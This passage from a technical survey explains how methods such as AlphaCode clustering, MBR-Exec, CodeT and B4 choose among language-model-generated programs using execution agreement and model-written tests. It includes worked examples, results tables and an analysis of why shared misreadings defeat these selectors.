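The simplest remedy is to leave such tasks out. *Can LLMs Generate High-Quality Test Cases for Algorithm Problems?* (2025) excludes every problem that needs a special checker, so its results cover only tasks for which comparing outputs is enough. Finding the tasks to exclude can be difficult. *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (2026) looks for problems where newly generated tests reject many solutions already labelled correct. On 34 of 257 sampled problems, the share of these solutions that passed fell by more than 25 percentage points, exceeding the paper's limit. Such a drop can occur because a problem has several valid outputs, but also because of bad tests or mislabelled solutions.

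A tester without labelled solutions can see only whether the candidate programs disagree. Excluding every task on which they disagree would remove many tasks that have several valid outputs, but it would also remove tasks where the comparison had found a real fault and keep tasks where all the programs give the same wrong answer.

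## AlphaCode: grouping sampled programs by what they output

The interceptor experiments compared at most 48 programs. AlphaCode, DeepMind's system for solving programming-contest problems, generates up to a million programs for one problem but can submit only ten. In *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (2022), Li, Choi and colleagues chose the ten by running the programs on the same inputs and grouping those whose outputs matched.

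### From a million programs to ten

A contest problem comes with a written description and one or two example tests. The judge also has hidden tests and accepts a program only if it passes all of them. AlphaCode's language model writes half of its programs in Python and half in C++. To make the programs less alike, Li and colleagues also randomly vary the topic labels and difficulty ratings in the prompt.

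AlphaCode first discards every program that fails an example test, which removes about 99% of them. No programs remain for roughly one problem in ten, but thousands remain for others, and many of these do the same thing in slightly different code.

To tell them apart, Li and colleagues trained a second model to write test inputs, without expected outputs, from the problem description. AlphaCode runs up to 8,192 of the remaining programs on 50 of these inputs and clusters programs whose outputs are identical. It then submits one program from each cluster, starting with the largest. If there are fewer than ten clusters, it returns to the largest and submits another program from it.

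Starting with the largest cluster worked best. Li and colleagues suggest this is because programs can be wrong in many ways, while correct programs tend to behave alike.

The table shows how many of 117 contest problems two versions of the model solved with ten submissions per problem, first using the example tests alone and then adding clustering. The versions have about 1 billion and 41 billion parameters, which are the numbers adjusted during training.

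| Programs sampled per problem | 1B, examples only | 1B, with clustering | 41B, examples only | 41B, with clustering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 12.4% | 12.2% | 16.9% | 21.0% |
| 10,000 | 17.3% | 18.0% | 23.9% | 26.2% |
| 100,000 | 21.5% | 24.1% | 28.2% | 31.8% |
| 1,000,000 | 24.2% | 28.4% | 31.8% | 34.2% |

Clustering helped the smaller model more as the number of programs grew. With 1,000 samples it could make almost no difference, because on average only about six programs passed the example tests and AlphaCode could submit them all. The larger model's gain at 1,000 samples seems not to fit this pattern, but it amounts to about five problems. On a separate set of 165 problems, the gain was only 0.8 percentage points with 1,000 samples and about 2 points with 10,000 or 100,000.

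These gains are modest, and perfect selection would have solved many more problems. Most of the benefit came from the example tests, which have trusted expected outputs.

### Why ten submissions are more forgiving than one

Suppose 1,000 programs pass the example tests: 600 produce the same wrong outputs, 50 are correct and form one cluster, and the other 350 are wrong in various ways. Submitting one program from the largest cluster fails. Ten programs picked at random include a correct one about 40% of the time. If AlphaCode submits one program from each of the ten largest clusters, it always solves the problem, because the other 350 programs can form at most seven clusters of 50 or more, so the correct cluster ranks ninth at worst.

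With ten submissions, up to nine groups that each share a wrong answer can outnumber the correct programs without causing a failure.

This made a difference when Li and colleagues entered AlphaCode's programs in ten past contests on the website Codeforces. On average, AlphaCode ranked near the middle of the field. In the first of three runs, it solved 15 problems, nine with its first submission and the other six after one to eight wrong submissions each.

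Each wrong submission adds a time penalty, but the judge also acts as an oracle because it reports whether a submission is correct. A tester without an oracle could pick ten programs the same way but still not know which to trust.

### Choosing one program by agreement

In *Natural Language to Code Translation with Execution*, Shi, Fried and colleagues (2022) proposed MBR-Exec, which chooses the one program that agrees most with the others. MBR stands for minimum Bayes risk, which means choosing the option with the lowest expected loss. The loss between two programs is 0 if they give the same output on every input tried, and 1 if they differ on any input or if either one crashes. MBR-Exec adds up each program's losses against all the others and picks the program with the lowest total. Because differing on one input counts as much as differing on all of them, the chosen program always comes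 from the largest cluster of programs with matching outputs.

Shi and colleagues tested MBR-Exec on programs from Codex, mostly with a single input per problem. On Spider, a set of questions that a program answers by querying a database, an average sample was correct 48.5% of the time, while MBR-Exec's choice from 25 candidates was correct 63.6% of the time. Agreement may not explain all of this gain, because MBR-Exec also avoids queries that fail to run. A simpler rule did even better on Spider. Among the queries that ran, it chose the one to which Codex assigned the highest probability.

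They also tried a softer loss, equal to the share of inputs on which two programs' outputs differ. On MBPP, a set of basic Python problems, the two losses performed about equally well, but each problem had only three inputs, which leaves little room for partial agreement.

Functional Majority Voting, the selector in *Majority Voting for Code Generation*, also gives credit for partial agreement. It first discards any program that crashes, runs out of time or gives badly formatted output on any input. Let oᵢₖ be the output of program cᵢ on input k, and let K be the number of inputs. The program's score is

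S(cᵢ) = Σ_{j ≠ i} Σ_{k = 1…K} 1[oᵢₖ = oⱼₖ]

where 1[…] equals 1 if the two outputs match and 0 if they don't. The score counts how often the program agrees with another program on an input, and the program with the highest score wins.

A variant takes the majority output on each input separately. These majority outputs may not match those of any single program, so this variant cannot always be used to select one, but the outputs can serve as a training target.

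### Five programs, four inputs, three results

Suppose the task is to count the different words in a line of text, ignoring case. Five programs run on four inputs: "to be or not to be", "The the", "Dog dog cat" and an empty line. The correct answers are 4, 1, 2 and 0.

Programs A and B treat "The" and "the" as different words. Program C is right except that it returns 1 for an empty line. Program D skips a word only if it matches the word just before it. Program E starts at 1, even if the line is empty, and adds 1 for each later word that differs from the first.

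| Program | "to be or not to be" | "The the" | "Dog dog cat" | Empty line | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 6 |
| B | 4 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 6 |
| C | 4 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 7 |
| D | 6 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 6 |
| E | 5 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| Majority output | 4 | 1 | 2 | 0 | |

Strict clustering picks A or B, since they are the only two programs that match each other on every input, but both are wrong on half of the inputs. Functional Majority Voting picks C, which agrees with A on one input, B on one, D on two and E on three, for a total of 7. The majority output is right on all four inputs, but none of the five programs produces it on all four.

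Adding an input on which all five programs agree would not affect which program is chosen, because it would leave the clusters as they are and raise every score by four.

### When the most common behaviour is usually wrong

On very hard problems, correct programs can be so rare that the size of a cluster doesn't indicate whether its programs are correct. *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models* (Samadi, Ficek and colleagues, 2025) reports this for the 2025 International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest with six problems divided into 39 subtasks. The paper's method, GenCluster, had OpenAI's model gpt-oss-120b write 5,000 programs for each subtask. The model also wrote 100 programs that generate test inputs and 100 that check whether an input is valid. GenCluster kept an input if at least 75% of the checkers accepted it, then clustered the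 candidate programs by their outputs, as AlphaCode does.

It ranks the clusters with a tournament. Each cluster plays ten matches against randomly chosen clusters, represented by the program for which the model wrote the longest reasoning. In each match, the model compares the two programs and picks one as better. Programs from the clusters with the most wins are submitted first, within the contest's limit of 50 submissions per problem.

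| Rule for choosing submissions | Score out of 600 |
|---|---|
| Random programs | 300 |
| Largest clusters first | 300 |
| Clusters whose outputs are most common on each input first | 314 |
| Tournament between random members of each cluster | 406 |
| Tournament between the members with the longest reasoning | 447 |

Ranking clusters by size was no better than submitting programs at random, and counting agreement input by input added only 14 points. The tournament raised the score to 447, enough for a gold medal. These scores come from one contest and a single set of 5,000 programs per subtask, but the gap is large.

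In the tournament, the model reads the code, so it uses information that the outputs alone don't contain. The tournament takes about 7.3 billion tokens, as many as writing the programs did. Since the same model wrote the programs, it may miss mistakes that it tends to make.

The tournament has a smaller advantage on easier problems. *Majority Voting for Code Generation* compared the selectors on LiveCodeBench, with 64 programs per problem from the small model Qwen3-4B-Thinking. On average, 37.7% of samples were correct. Choosing the program whose text was most similar to the others raised accuracy to 48.1%, and GenCluster raised it to 52.7%. Functional Majority Voting matched or beat GenCluster without further model calls.

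For a related model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, an average sample was correct 30.8% of the time, while the program chosen by Functional Majority Voting was correct 41.2% of the time. At least one of the 64 programs was correct on 48.9% of problems, so voting achieved a little over half of the improvement possible with perfect selection.

However, the comparison used the benchmark's own test inputs, the same ones that decided whether a program counted as correct. Programs in the same cluster gave identical outputs on these inputs, so they were either all correct or all incorrect. The results therefore show how well the selectors work with ideal inputs, but not how much accuracy they lose when a model has to write the inputs.

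### How weak inputs put right and wrong programs together

Programs in the same cluster agree on the inputs tried but may differ on others. If none of the inputs in the word-counting example had contained a capital letter, programs A and B would have been in the same cluster as a fully correct program. The selector could then choose the right cluster and still return a wrong program. If the cluster has 60 correct programs and 30 wrong ones, a random pick from it is wrong a third of the time.

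Weak inputs can also change which cluster is largest. Suppose 40 programs are correct, 30 have one fault and 25 have another. If the inputs distinguish all three groups, the correct cluster is the largest. But if the two faults produce the same outputs on every input tried, the 55 faulty programs form a single cluster that is larger than the correct one.

*Semantic Voting* measured how much poor inputs hurt results on HumanEval+, a version of HumanEval with about 80 times as many tests. It kept the candidate programs fixed and changed only the source of the inputs. The table shows the results of strict clustering for Google's Gemini 3 Flash.

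| Source of the inputs | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Examples in the problem description | 86.6% |
| Random values of the right type | 89.4% |
| Inputs that a model wrote directly | 95.8% |
| Inputs that a model wrote after listing kinds of case | 97.2% |

In the last method, the model first lists categories such as "an empty list" or "a sorted list with duplicates" and then writes several inputs for each. Across three models, the source of the inputs changed accuracy by up to 11.3 points. With the inputs held fixed, accuracy differed by at most 1.4 points among strict clustering, a form of weighted voting, and a version of MBR-Exec that counts agreement input by input.

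The voting rule can still matter. These were strong models on easy problems, and typically 38 to 48 of the 50 sampled programs behaved identically, so almost any rule would pick the same behaviour. Even with good inputs, strict clustering made 119 errors over 18 combinations of model, benchmark and reasoning setting on problems where a correct program was available, because the correct behaviour was not the most common one. In 88 of these cases, the model's single answer without random sampling was correct. The largest cluster had only about 26 of the 50 programs on average, so a tester could treat a small majority as a warning.

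Invalid inputs cause the opposite problem by splitting correct programs into several clusters. If a task promises a non-empty list, one correct program may crash on an empty list while another returns zero. Li and colleagues found that invalid inputs could still help to separate programs, but they are dangerous if the selector discards every program that crashes. On HumanEval+, a vote with that rule solved 65.9% of problems with Gemini 3 Flash, while strict clustering that recorded the crashes and kept the programs solved 96.3%. Functional Majority Voting also discards programs that crash, which did no visible harm on LiveCodeBench's own inputs but could do serious harm with inputs from a model.

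Another source of inputs is fuzzing, in which a tool repeatedly changes an input at random and saves the versions that reach new parts of the code. *Code Generation by Differential Test Time Scaling* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) fuzzed one of the candidate programs and ran all of them on the saved inputs. It divided the programs into two clusters according to how often their outputs differed, then picked the most central program in the larger cluster. This solved between 0.5 and 13.5 percentage points more problems on LiveCodeBench than taking one program from the model. Fuzzing needs few or no extra model calls, but if the fuzzed program has no code for a special case, the tool may discard inputs that trigger it because they don't reach any new code.

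### Searching for an input that separates two programs

A tester can search directly for an input that makes two programs behave differently, rather than hoping to come across one. *Inference-Time Code Selection via Symbolic Equivalence Partitioning* (Cho, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does this with symbolic execution, which treats the input as an unknown and records the conditions, such as x > 0, under which a program takes each path. A solver then looks for an input that meets those conditions and makes the two programs behave differently.

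Their method first discards the programs that fail the public examples. It then compares each remaining program with a representative of each existing group, starting with the largest. If the solver finds an input on which the two programs give different outputs, the method moves on to the next group. If the solver finds no such input within 15 seconds, the method treats the two programs as equivalent. A program that matches no existing group starts a new one. Finally, the method returns the representative of the largest group.

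One LiveCodeBench problem is to find the largest product of one or more numbers chosen from a list of up to 13 small integers. Ten sampled programs all passed the public examples. The solver found that on the list 0, 0, −1, one program correctly returned 0 and another returned 1. Further searches divided the ten programs into four groups, and all seven programs in the largest group were correct.

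Cho and colleagues tested seven models, with ten programs per problem. On 438 LiveCodeBench problems, average accuracy rose from 56.5% for one sample to 64.7%. At least one of the ten programs was correct for 70.4% of those problems. On HumanEval+, average accuracy rose from 75.4% to 82.6%.

About half of the LiveCodeBench gain depended on the public examples. Without that first step, accuracy fell to 60.7%, about the same as the 61.1% for CodeT, an older method that uses model-written tests with expected outputs. Cases where most programs in the largest group were wrong rose from 78 to 151.

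Programs can also still end up in the wrong group because of the time limit. Cho and colleagues checked the solver's decisions on pairs with at least one correct program, and about 88% matched the benchmark's verdicts. Across all models and sample sizes, there were 8,969 cases in which at least two programs were correct. In 505 of them (5.6%), the largest group contained mostly wrong programs or had a wrong program as its representative despite containing a correct one.

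A perfect solver would remove the errors that come from grouping different programs together, but not those that come from shared wrong answers.

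## CodeT: programs and tests that vouch for each other

AlphaCode and MBR-Exec run candidate programs on inputs that have no expected outputs, so they can only compare the programs with each other. In *CODET*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022) had one language model write both the programs and the tests for a problem, including the expected outputs, then looked for a group of programs that agreed with a group of tests. The model's tests may be wrong too. Sun, Zhang and colleagues point out in *ACES* (2026) that this makes the problem circular, because a tester needs correct tests to recognise the correct programs and correct programs to recognise the correct tests.

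### How CodeT chooses a program

The model first writes programs from the problem description, usually 100 of them. It then writes tests after receiving the same description followed by an empty function, a comment about checking that the function is correct, and the word "assert", which begins a test in Python. For HumanEval, Chen, Zhang and colleagues repeated the test-writing step 100 times per problem and kept up to five tests each time, which gave about 400 tests per problem from the Codex models. They removed the worked examples from the descriptions so that the model could not copy them into its tests.

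CodeT runs every program on every test and records the results in a passing matrix, a table with a row for each program and a column for each test. It groups the programs that pass exactly the same tests. Such a group, together with the tests it passes, is a consensus set. If Sₓ is the set's programs and Sᵧ its tests, then

score = |Sₓ| × |Sᵧ|

where the bars stand for the number of members. CodeT returns any program from the set with the highest score. The paper calls this dual execution agreement, because a program gains from agreeing with other programs and from agreeing with tests.

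The idea comes from RANSAC, a 1981 algorithm for fitting a line or shape to data with many bad measurements. RANSAC makes a guess from a few data points and counts how many others fit it. In CodeT, a program and a test it passes together form a guess about the correct behaviour, and the score counts the program–test pairs that fit the guess.

This relies on two assumptions: the programs and tests are independent random samples from the model, and wrong programs tend to be wrong in different ways, so two of them rarely pass exactly the same tests by chance.

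### Adding two numbers

Chen, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *B4*, use a small example in which the task is to "return the sum of a and b". There are four programs and five tests. Programs 1 and 2 are correct, and tests 4 and 5 have wrong expected outputs. The table shows one choice of programs and tests that produces the paper's passing matrix. (In Python, 0 to the power of 0 is 1.)

| Program | Test 1: 1 and 2 give 3 | Test 2: 0 and 0 give 0 | Test 3: 2 and 2 give 4 | Test 4: 3 and 1 give 3 | Test 5: 2 and 3 give 6 |
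|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: a + b | pass | pass | pass | fail | fail |
| 2: b + a | pass | pass | pass | fail | fail |
| 3: a × b | fail | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| 4: a to the power of b | fail | fail | pass | pass | fail |

The simplest selector picks the program that passes the most tests. Here that is program 3, which passes four tests but multiplies the numbers instead of adding them. It passes tests 2 and 3 because multiplying and adding give the same result on those inputs, and tests 4 and 5 because their expected outputs contain the same mistake. A correct program passes every correct test but no wrong ones, so a wrong program can outscore it by passing some easy correct tests as well as the wrong tests that match its mistake.

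CodeT picks correctly here. Programs 1 and 2 pass three tests, so their consensus set scores 2 × 3 = 6. Program 3 scores 1 × 4 = 4 and program 4 scores 1 × 2 = 2.

If a fifth program also multiplies, its consensus set with program 3 scores 2 × 4 = 8, which beats 6, so CodeT returns a program that multiplies. The correct programs no longer outnumber the multiplying ones, so the two wrong tests determine the result. Nothing in the matrix marks tests 4 and 5 as wrong, so a tester would see only two pairs of programs, one passing three tests and the other four. A third correct program would reverse the result by raising the correct set's score to 3 × 3 = 9.

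### The original experiments

Chen, Zhang and colleagues tested CodeT on three versions of Codex and two other models, InCoder and CodeGen. The table gives the percentage of HumanEval problems solved. The second column gives results for their own reconstruction of AlphaCode's clustering, and the last shows what a perfect selector would achieve.

| Model | One program | Largest output cluster | CodeT | At least one of 100 correct |
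|---|---|---|---|---|
| code-cushman-001 | 33.5% | 39.6% | 44.5% | 77.4% |
| code-davinci-001 | 39.0% | 41.6% | 50.2% | 84.1% |
| code-davinci-002 | 47.0% | 55.1% | 65.8% | 92.1% |
| InCoder | 16.4% | 17.7% | 20.6% | 47.5% |
| CodeGen | 29.7% | 27.3% | 36.7% | 73.7% |

With code-davinci-002, the strongest of the five, CodeT also raised pass@1 from 58.1% to 67.7% on MBPP. The gain was much smaller on CodeContests, a set of hard contest problems that DeepMind released with AlphaCode, where pass@1 rose from 0.7% to 2.1%.

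All five models are obsolete, but the experiments that changed parts of the method are still informative. With code-davinci-002, CodeT solved 65.8% of HumanEval problems when it scored consensus sets by both their number of programs and their number of tests, 55.9% when it counted only programs, and 58.4% when it counted only tests. For the two weaker versions of Codex, counting only tests was worse than taking a single program. With at most ten tests per problem instead of about 400, CodeT still solved 56.5% with code-davinci-002.

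These experiments multiplied the number of tests by the square root of the number of programs, because Chen, Zhang and colleagues considered passing more tests stronger evidence than having more matching programs. If one program passes five tests and five programs pass only one test, the plain product gives both sets a score of 5, but the square root lowers the second score to 2.2.

The square root reverses the result in one of the paper's own examples of success, a task to remove the vowels from a text. Of the 100 programs, 41 failed to handle capital letters and passed 147 tests, while 31 correct programs passed 170. The plain product favours the wrong set by 6,027 to 5,270, but with the square root the correct set wins by about 947 to 941. In the addition example, CodeT with the square root still picks a correct program from the original four and a wrong one once a second program multiplies.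 Adding a third correct program no longer corrects the choice, because the wrong set still wins by about 5.7 to 5.2.

*B4* uses explicit probabilities to derive a different score. *A Theoretical Analysis of Test-Driven Code Generation* (2026) interprets CodeT's score as the geometric mean of two estimates of the model's self-consistency, one from its programs and one from its tests. Replacing the strict estimate from the programs with a smoother one consistently improved results.

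Another experiment compared the model's tests with trusted ones. Chen, Zhang and colleagues put one worked example back into each problem description and discarded the programs that failed it. On CodeContests, a random choice from the remaining programs was correct 9.9% of the time. CodeT without this filter reached 3.2%, even with up to 250 model-written tests per problem, and CodeT applied after the filter reached 9.6%. On the easiest problems in APPS, a collection from coding websites, applying CodeT after the filter raised accuracy from 43.6% to 49.6%. The researchers attribute the poor result on CodeContests to low-quality tests.

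### CodeT with newer models

CodeT still helps newer models, but it achieves only part of the improvement that a perfect selector would. In the comparison by Cho and colleagues, it raised average accuracy on HumanEval+ from 75.4% to 79.3%. A perfect selector would have reached 87.3%, the share of problems with at least one correct program. CodeT therefore achieved about a third of the possible improvement, and it achieved the same share on LiveCodeBench.

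The gain varied widely between models. On LiveCodeBench, Phi-4-reasoning improved from 73.3% to 83.4%, but Qwen3-14B improved only from 83.0% to 83.2%. Writing the LiveCodeBench tests took about 11 hours per model on average on an H100 graphics processor.

*SPARK* (Taherkhani, Hemmati and colleagues, 2026) tested CodeT with OpenAI's o4-mini, DeepSeek R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on three benchmarks. Accuracy rose by 1.3 to 5.2 percentage points in eight of the nine model-benchmark combinations. It fell from 29.1% to 25.6% for Gemini on BigCodeBench, a set of tasks that use real software libraries.

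In *Entropy-Regularized Rank-Masked Policy Optimization for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning in Code Generation*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) varied the number of programs. They used Qwen3-4B without its step-by-step reasoning mode and sampled 32 tests for each LiveCodeBench problem.

| Programs per problem | CodeT's choice is correct | At least one program is correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26.0% | 26.0% |
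| 4 | 28.6% | 31.1% |
| 8 | 28.0% | 32.9% |
| 16 | 28.0% | 34.4% |
| 32 | 29.1% | 35.9% |

CodeT achieved about half of the possible improvement when choosing among four programs, but less than a third when choosing among 32. The 28 extra programs gave it a correct program to choose on another 4.8% of problems, yet its accuracy rose by only half a percentage point. A separate model trained to score answers did no better, picking a correct program on 27.4% of problems when given 32.

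The result may understate what CodeT can do. Xu and colleagues used 32 tests per problem, while the original experiments used about 400. They also describe their version as ranking groups by size, so it may have ignored how many tests each group passed.

### When programs and tests share a misreading

In the original experiments with code-cushman-001, CodeT did not rank a correct program first on 53 of the 164 HumanEval problems, even though the model had written one. Chen, Zhang and colleagues examined these cases by hand and attributed about 20% to causes such as ambiguous descriptions, special cases that the tests missed and missing import statements. In the rest, the model had misunderstood the problem.

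One ambiguous problem asks for a program that sorts a list in ascending or descending order, depending on whether "sum( first index value, last index value)" is odd or even. The correct reading is to add the first and last numbers. Three programs did this and passed 158 tests, while four added up the whole list and passed 138. Multiplying the number of programs by the number of tests gives the incorrect group the higher score, 552 to 474. Using the square root of the number of programs narrows its lead to about 276 to 274.

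Another problem asks for the smallest sum of any run of consecutive numbers in a list. CodeT ranked a consensus set of 16 wrong programs and 102 tests above the correct set, which had 7 programs and 96 tests. One of the wrong programs restarts its running total whenever the total falls below zero, which is the right method for finding the *largest* sum. Given the list −1, −2, it returns −2, but the whole list sums to −3. The wrong programs passed more of the model's tests than the correct ones did, so the tests made CodeT's mistake worse.

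Sampling the programs and tests separately does not prevent this. Suppose a model misreads a description 60% of the time, whether it is writing a program or a test. Out of 100 programs and 100 tests, we can expect 60 of each to follow the misreading and 40 of each to be correct. If every test distinguishes the two readings, the wrong consensus set scores 60 × 60 = 3,600 and the correct one scores 40 × 40 = 1,600. A vote among the programs would favour the misreading by 1.5 to 1, while CodeT favours it by 2.25 to 1, because the tests only measure the popularity of the same misreading a second time. Drawing more samples would make CodeT more likely to choose the wrong set.

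Now suppose the 60 wrong tests come from unrelated arithmetic errors. The 60 programs that misread the problem fail all of these tests, because their wrong outputs don't match the wrong outputs in the tests, and they also fail the 40 correct tests. Their score is zero, and the correct set wins with 1,600 even though most of the programs and tests are wrong.

CodeT therefore needs mistakes in the programs to be unrelated to mistakes in the tests, which sampling them separately does not guarantee. A confusing problem description makes both kinds of mistake more likely, just as a difficult input made programs in Knight and Leveson's experiment fail together. Chen, Hong and colleagues acknowledge that when a model misreads a problem, it can write wrong tests that its wrong programs pass.

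The link becomes stronger if the model sees its program before it writes the tests. Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, collected faulty programs from five models, leaving out any that failed more than half of a benchmark's tests. The models then wrote tests either from the description alone or later in the same conversation as the faulty program. A test detected the fault if the faulty program failed it and the reference implementation passed it. Tests written from the description alone detected about 25% of the faults, compared with 14% for tests written after the program.

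Tests from the description alone detected the most faults, probably because their expected outputs were more often correct, although Konstantinou and colleagues did not measure that correctness directly. Their inputs were often less likely than those of the other tests to make the faulty program's output differ from the reference's. Neither the number of tests nor the share of the code they ran explained the gap.

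CodeT avoids this problem because the model never sees the programs when it writes the tests. But even tests written from the description alone missed three quarters of the faults, though the collection excluded the faults that were easiest to find.

Some wrong tests contain errors that the candidate programs don't share. *Consistency Meets Verification* (2026), which uses a version of CodeT's agreement rule to discard bad tests, examined 100 invalid tests written by models. In 28 of them, the test required behaviour that wasn't in the specification, and in 15 the model had misunderstood what the function should do. According to the paper, programs that follow the description closely will fail such tests, which reveals that the tests are wrong. This doesn't work if most of the programs also implement the invented requirement.

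### Making the mistakes less alike

Describing the problem in several ways can weaken a shared misreading. Taherkhani and colleagues give the example of a program that must write statistics to a table. With the original description, the model repeatedly labelled a column "field", but the benchmark's tests required "key". When the researchers rephrased the instruction as a question, the model used "key".

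SPARK, a method by Taherkhani and colleagues, has GPT-4o reword each description, for example by changing verbs or renaming the function. The model under test writes programs and tests for the original and reworded versions, and SPARK applies CodeT's score to all of them together. With all 14 kinds of rewording, SPARK did worse than CodeT in four of the nine combinations of model and benchmark. After the researchers used a different benchmark to choose which rewordings to keep, SPARK matched or beat CodeT in all nine, with an average gain of about one percentage point. The largest gain over CodeT was 4.1 points, in the one combination where CodeT had done worse than a single program, and SPARK beat the single program there by only 0.6 points.

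The tests can also come from a different model. When Chen, Zhang and colleagues gave CodeGen's programs the tests written by code-davinci-002, accuracy on HumanEval rose from 36.7% to 47.7%. Code-davinci-002 also wrote better tests than CodeGen, so the gain doesn't show that the two models made different mistakes. Using code-davinci-002's tests raised the accuracy of the two weaker versions of Codex by only about two percentage points.

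*ACES* keeps the same programs and tests but gives some tests more weight. Sun and colleagues call a test misleading if wrong programs pass it more often than correct ones. To find such tests without knowing which programs are correct, they set aside one test at a time and rank the programs by how many of the other tests they pass. The test gets more weight if the programs that pass it tend to rank high, and little or none if they tend to rank low. With programs and tests from GPT-3.5-Turbo, this weighting solved 84.2% of HumanEval problems, compared with 80.5% for counting passed tests.

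The simpler of the paper's two versions assumes that tests favour correct programs on average. This assumption fails in the addition example, where test 1 favours the correct programs exactly as strongly as test 4 favours the wrong ones, tests 2 and 5 cancel out in the same way, and every program passes test 3. With the original four programs, this version gives weight only to tests 2 and 5 and picks the program that multiplies, whereas CodeT picks a correct one.

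## B4: when agreement between programs and tests can be trusted

CodeT's score is a rule of thumb, and the versions with and without the square root can choose different programs. Chen, Hong and colleagues instead modeled the passing matrix as the output of a simple random process and worked out which programs are most likely to be correct under that model. They named the method B4 because its score multiplies four Beta functions.

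### The model

Each of the N programs is either correct or wrong, and so is each of the M tests. The selector sees only the passing matrix. A correct program passes every correct test and fails every wrong one, so all correct programs have identical rows. A wrong program can pass either kind of test by chance. The process has four unknown rates:

- θₓ, the chance that a program is correct
- θᵧ, the chance that a test is correct
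- θ₁, the chance that a wrong program passes a correct test
- θ₀, the chance that a wrong program passes a wrong test

The model assumes that whether one program or test is correct is independent of whether any other is. It also assumes that the chance of a program passing a test depends only on whether each is correct. It therefore treats matching results from two wrong programs as a coincidence, even when both programs contain the same mistake.

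### From the matrix to a score

Let x be a guess about which programs are correct, y a guess about which tests are correct, and E the passing matrix. By Bayes' theorem,

P(x, y | E) ∝ P(E | x, y) × P(x, y)

The best guess maximizes the right-hand side. There are 2^(N + M) guesses, but most contradict the matrix, because correct programs must pass exactly the correct tests. For each consensus set, B4 tries the guess that everything in the set is correct and everything outside it is wrong.

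Such a guess fixes all the results of the correct programs, so chance has to account only for those of the wrong ones. Suppose the wrong programs have m₁ results on correct tests, and n₁ of these are passes. If the selector knew θ₁, the probability of these results would be θ₁^n₁ × (1 − θ₁)^(m₁ − n₁). Since it doesn't, B4 averages over all values from 0 to 1, treating them as equally likely:

∫₀¹ θ₁^n₁ (1 − θ₁)^(m₁ − n₁) dθ₁ = B(n₁ + 1, m₁ − n₁ + 1)

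Here B is the Beta function, which for whole numbers equals (a − 1)!(b − 1)!/(a + b − 1)!. Doing the same for the other three rates gives

score = B(n₁ + 1, m₁ − n₁ + 1) × B(n₀ + 1, m₀ − n₀ + β₀) × B(nₓ + α, N − nₓ + 1) × B(nᵧ + α, M − nᵧ + 1)

where n₀ of the wrong programs' m₀ results on wrong tests are passes, and the set contains nₓ programs and nᵧ tests. The settings α and β₀ express beliefs held before seeing the matrix.

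The factor for θ₁ is larger when the guess attributes fewer results to chance, or when those results are nearly all passes or nearly all failures. It gives equal weight to high and low values of θ₁, because the measured values on HumanEval varied widely. The factor for θ₀ shrinks quickly as n₀ grows, because wrong programs rarely passed wrong tests on most HumanEval problems. The last two factors give larger sets higher scores, as CodeT does.

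### The addition example

In the addition example from the CodeT discussion, two programs add, one multiplies and one computes a power. The table shows B4's scores for the two leading sets, with α and β₀ both set to 10. The first column shows whether the guess that each set represents is correct or wrong.

| Factor | The two adding programs | The multiplying program |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong programs on correct tests | B(4, 4) = 1/140 | B(7, 7) = 1/12,012 |
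| Wrong programs on wrong tests | B(4, 11) = 1/4,004 | B(3, 11) = 1/858 |
| Number of correct programs | B(12, 3) = 1/1,092 | B(11, 4) = 1/4,004 |
| Number of correct tests | B(13, 3) = 1/1,365 | B(14, 2) = 1/210 |
| Score | 1.20 × 10⁻¹² | 1.15 × 10⁻¹³ |

B4 chooses addition over multiplication by about ten to one, mainly because of the first row. If the adding programs are correct, their ten results need no further explanation, and only six results on correct tests have to be due to chance, compared with twelve if multiplication is correct.

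Adding a second multiplying program changes B4's selection to the incorrect multiplying programs, as it did for CodeT. The adding programs' score falls to 2.2 × 10⁻¹⁵, while the multiplying programs score 8.5 × 10⁻¹⁴. The ratio in favour of the multiplying programs is 38 to 1, compared with 8 to 6 under CodeT.

The independence assumption causes this. If addition is correct, the new program is another wrong one, and B4 treats its five results as new coincidences, although they only repeat those of the first multiplying program. This divides the adding programs' score by 540. If multiplication is correct, the new program must produce exactly those results, so the multiplying programs' score falls by only about a quarter. A model that treated the two programs as one mistake made twice would count their shared results once. The adding programs would then score about 2.4 × 10⁻¹³ and rank first.

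With a third program that adds, B4 again favors the right choice, by about 7 to 1. B4 therefore has the same weakness as CodeT, in that it chooses a shared mistake once that mistake is common enough.

B4's choice also depends on its settings. In their experiments with real models, Chen, Hong and colleagues set α to 1,000 and β₀ to between 10,000 and a million. With α at 1,000 and β₀ at 10,000, B4 favors multiplication by 58 to 1, even with the original four programs. Wrong programs passed wrong tests three times if addition is correct but only twice if multiplication is correct, and the high β₀ penalizes the extra pass very heavily.

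Chen, Hong and colleagues acknowledge that misreadings can make such passes more common, and they suggest a larger β₀ to reflect this. But a larger β₀ makes shared mistakes seem less likely, because their formula gives θ₀ an average of 1/(1 + β₀) before any data.

### What the theorems guarantee

If the assumptions hold and the beliefs about the four rates are accurate, B4's score gives the true probability of each guess, up to a constant. One theorem bounds the error when the beliefs are inaccurate, but the bound is hard to calculate. It is divided by the probability of the observed matrix, which is tiny for a large matrix, and multiplied by constants specified only as positive and less than one.

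The other theorems concern simpler selectors. Choosing the program that passes the most tests becomes reliable as the number of correct tests grows, provided that wrong programs sometimes fail those tests. A correct program passes all of them, so its lead over wrong programs grows as more are added.

More programs have the opposite effect. Suppose there are 9 correct tests and 21 wrong ones, and a wrong program passes 40% of the correct tests and 10% of the wrong ones. It passes 5.7 tests on average, compared with 9 for a correct program, but about 9% of wrong programs pass at least 9. With 8 wrong programs, there is a 49% chance that they all score below the correct ones. With 80, the chance is below 0.1%. Extra correct programs don't help, because they all pass the same 9 tests.

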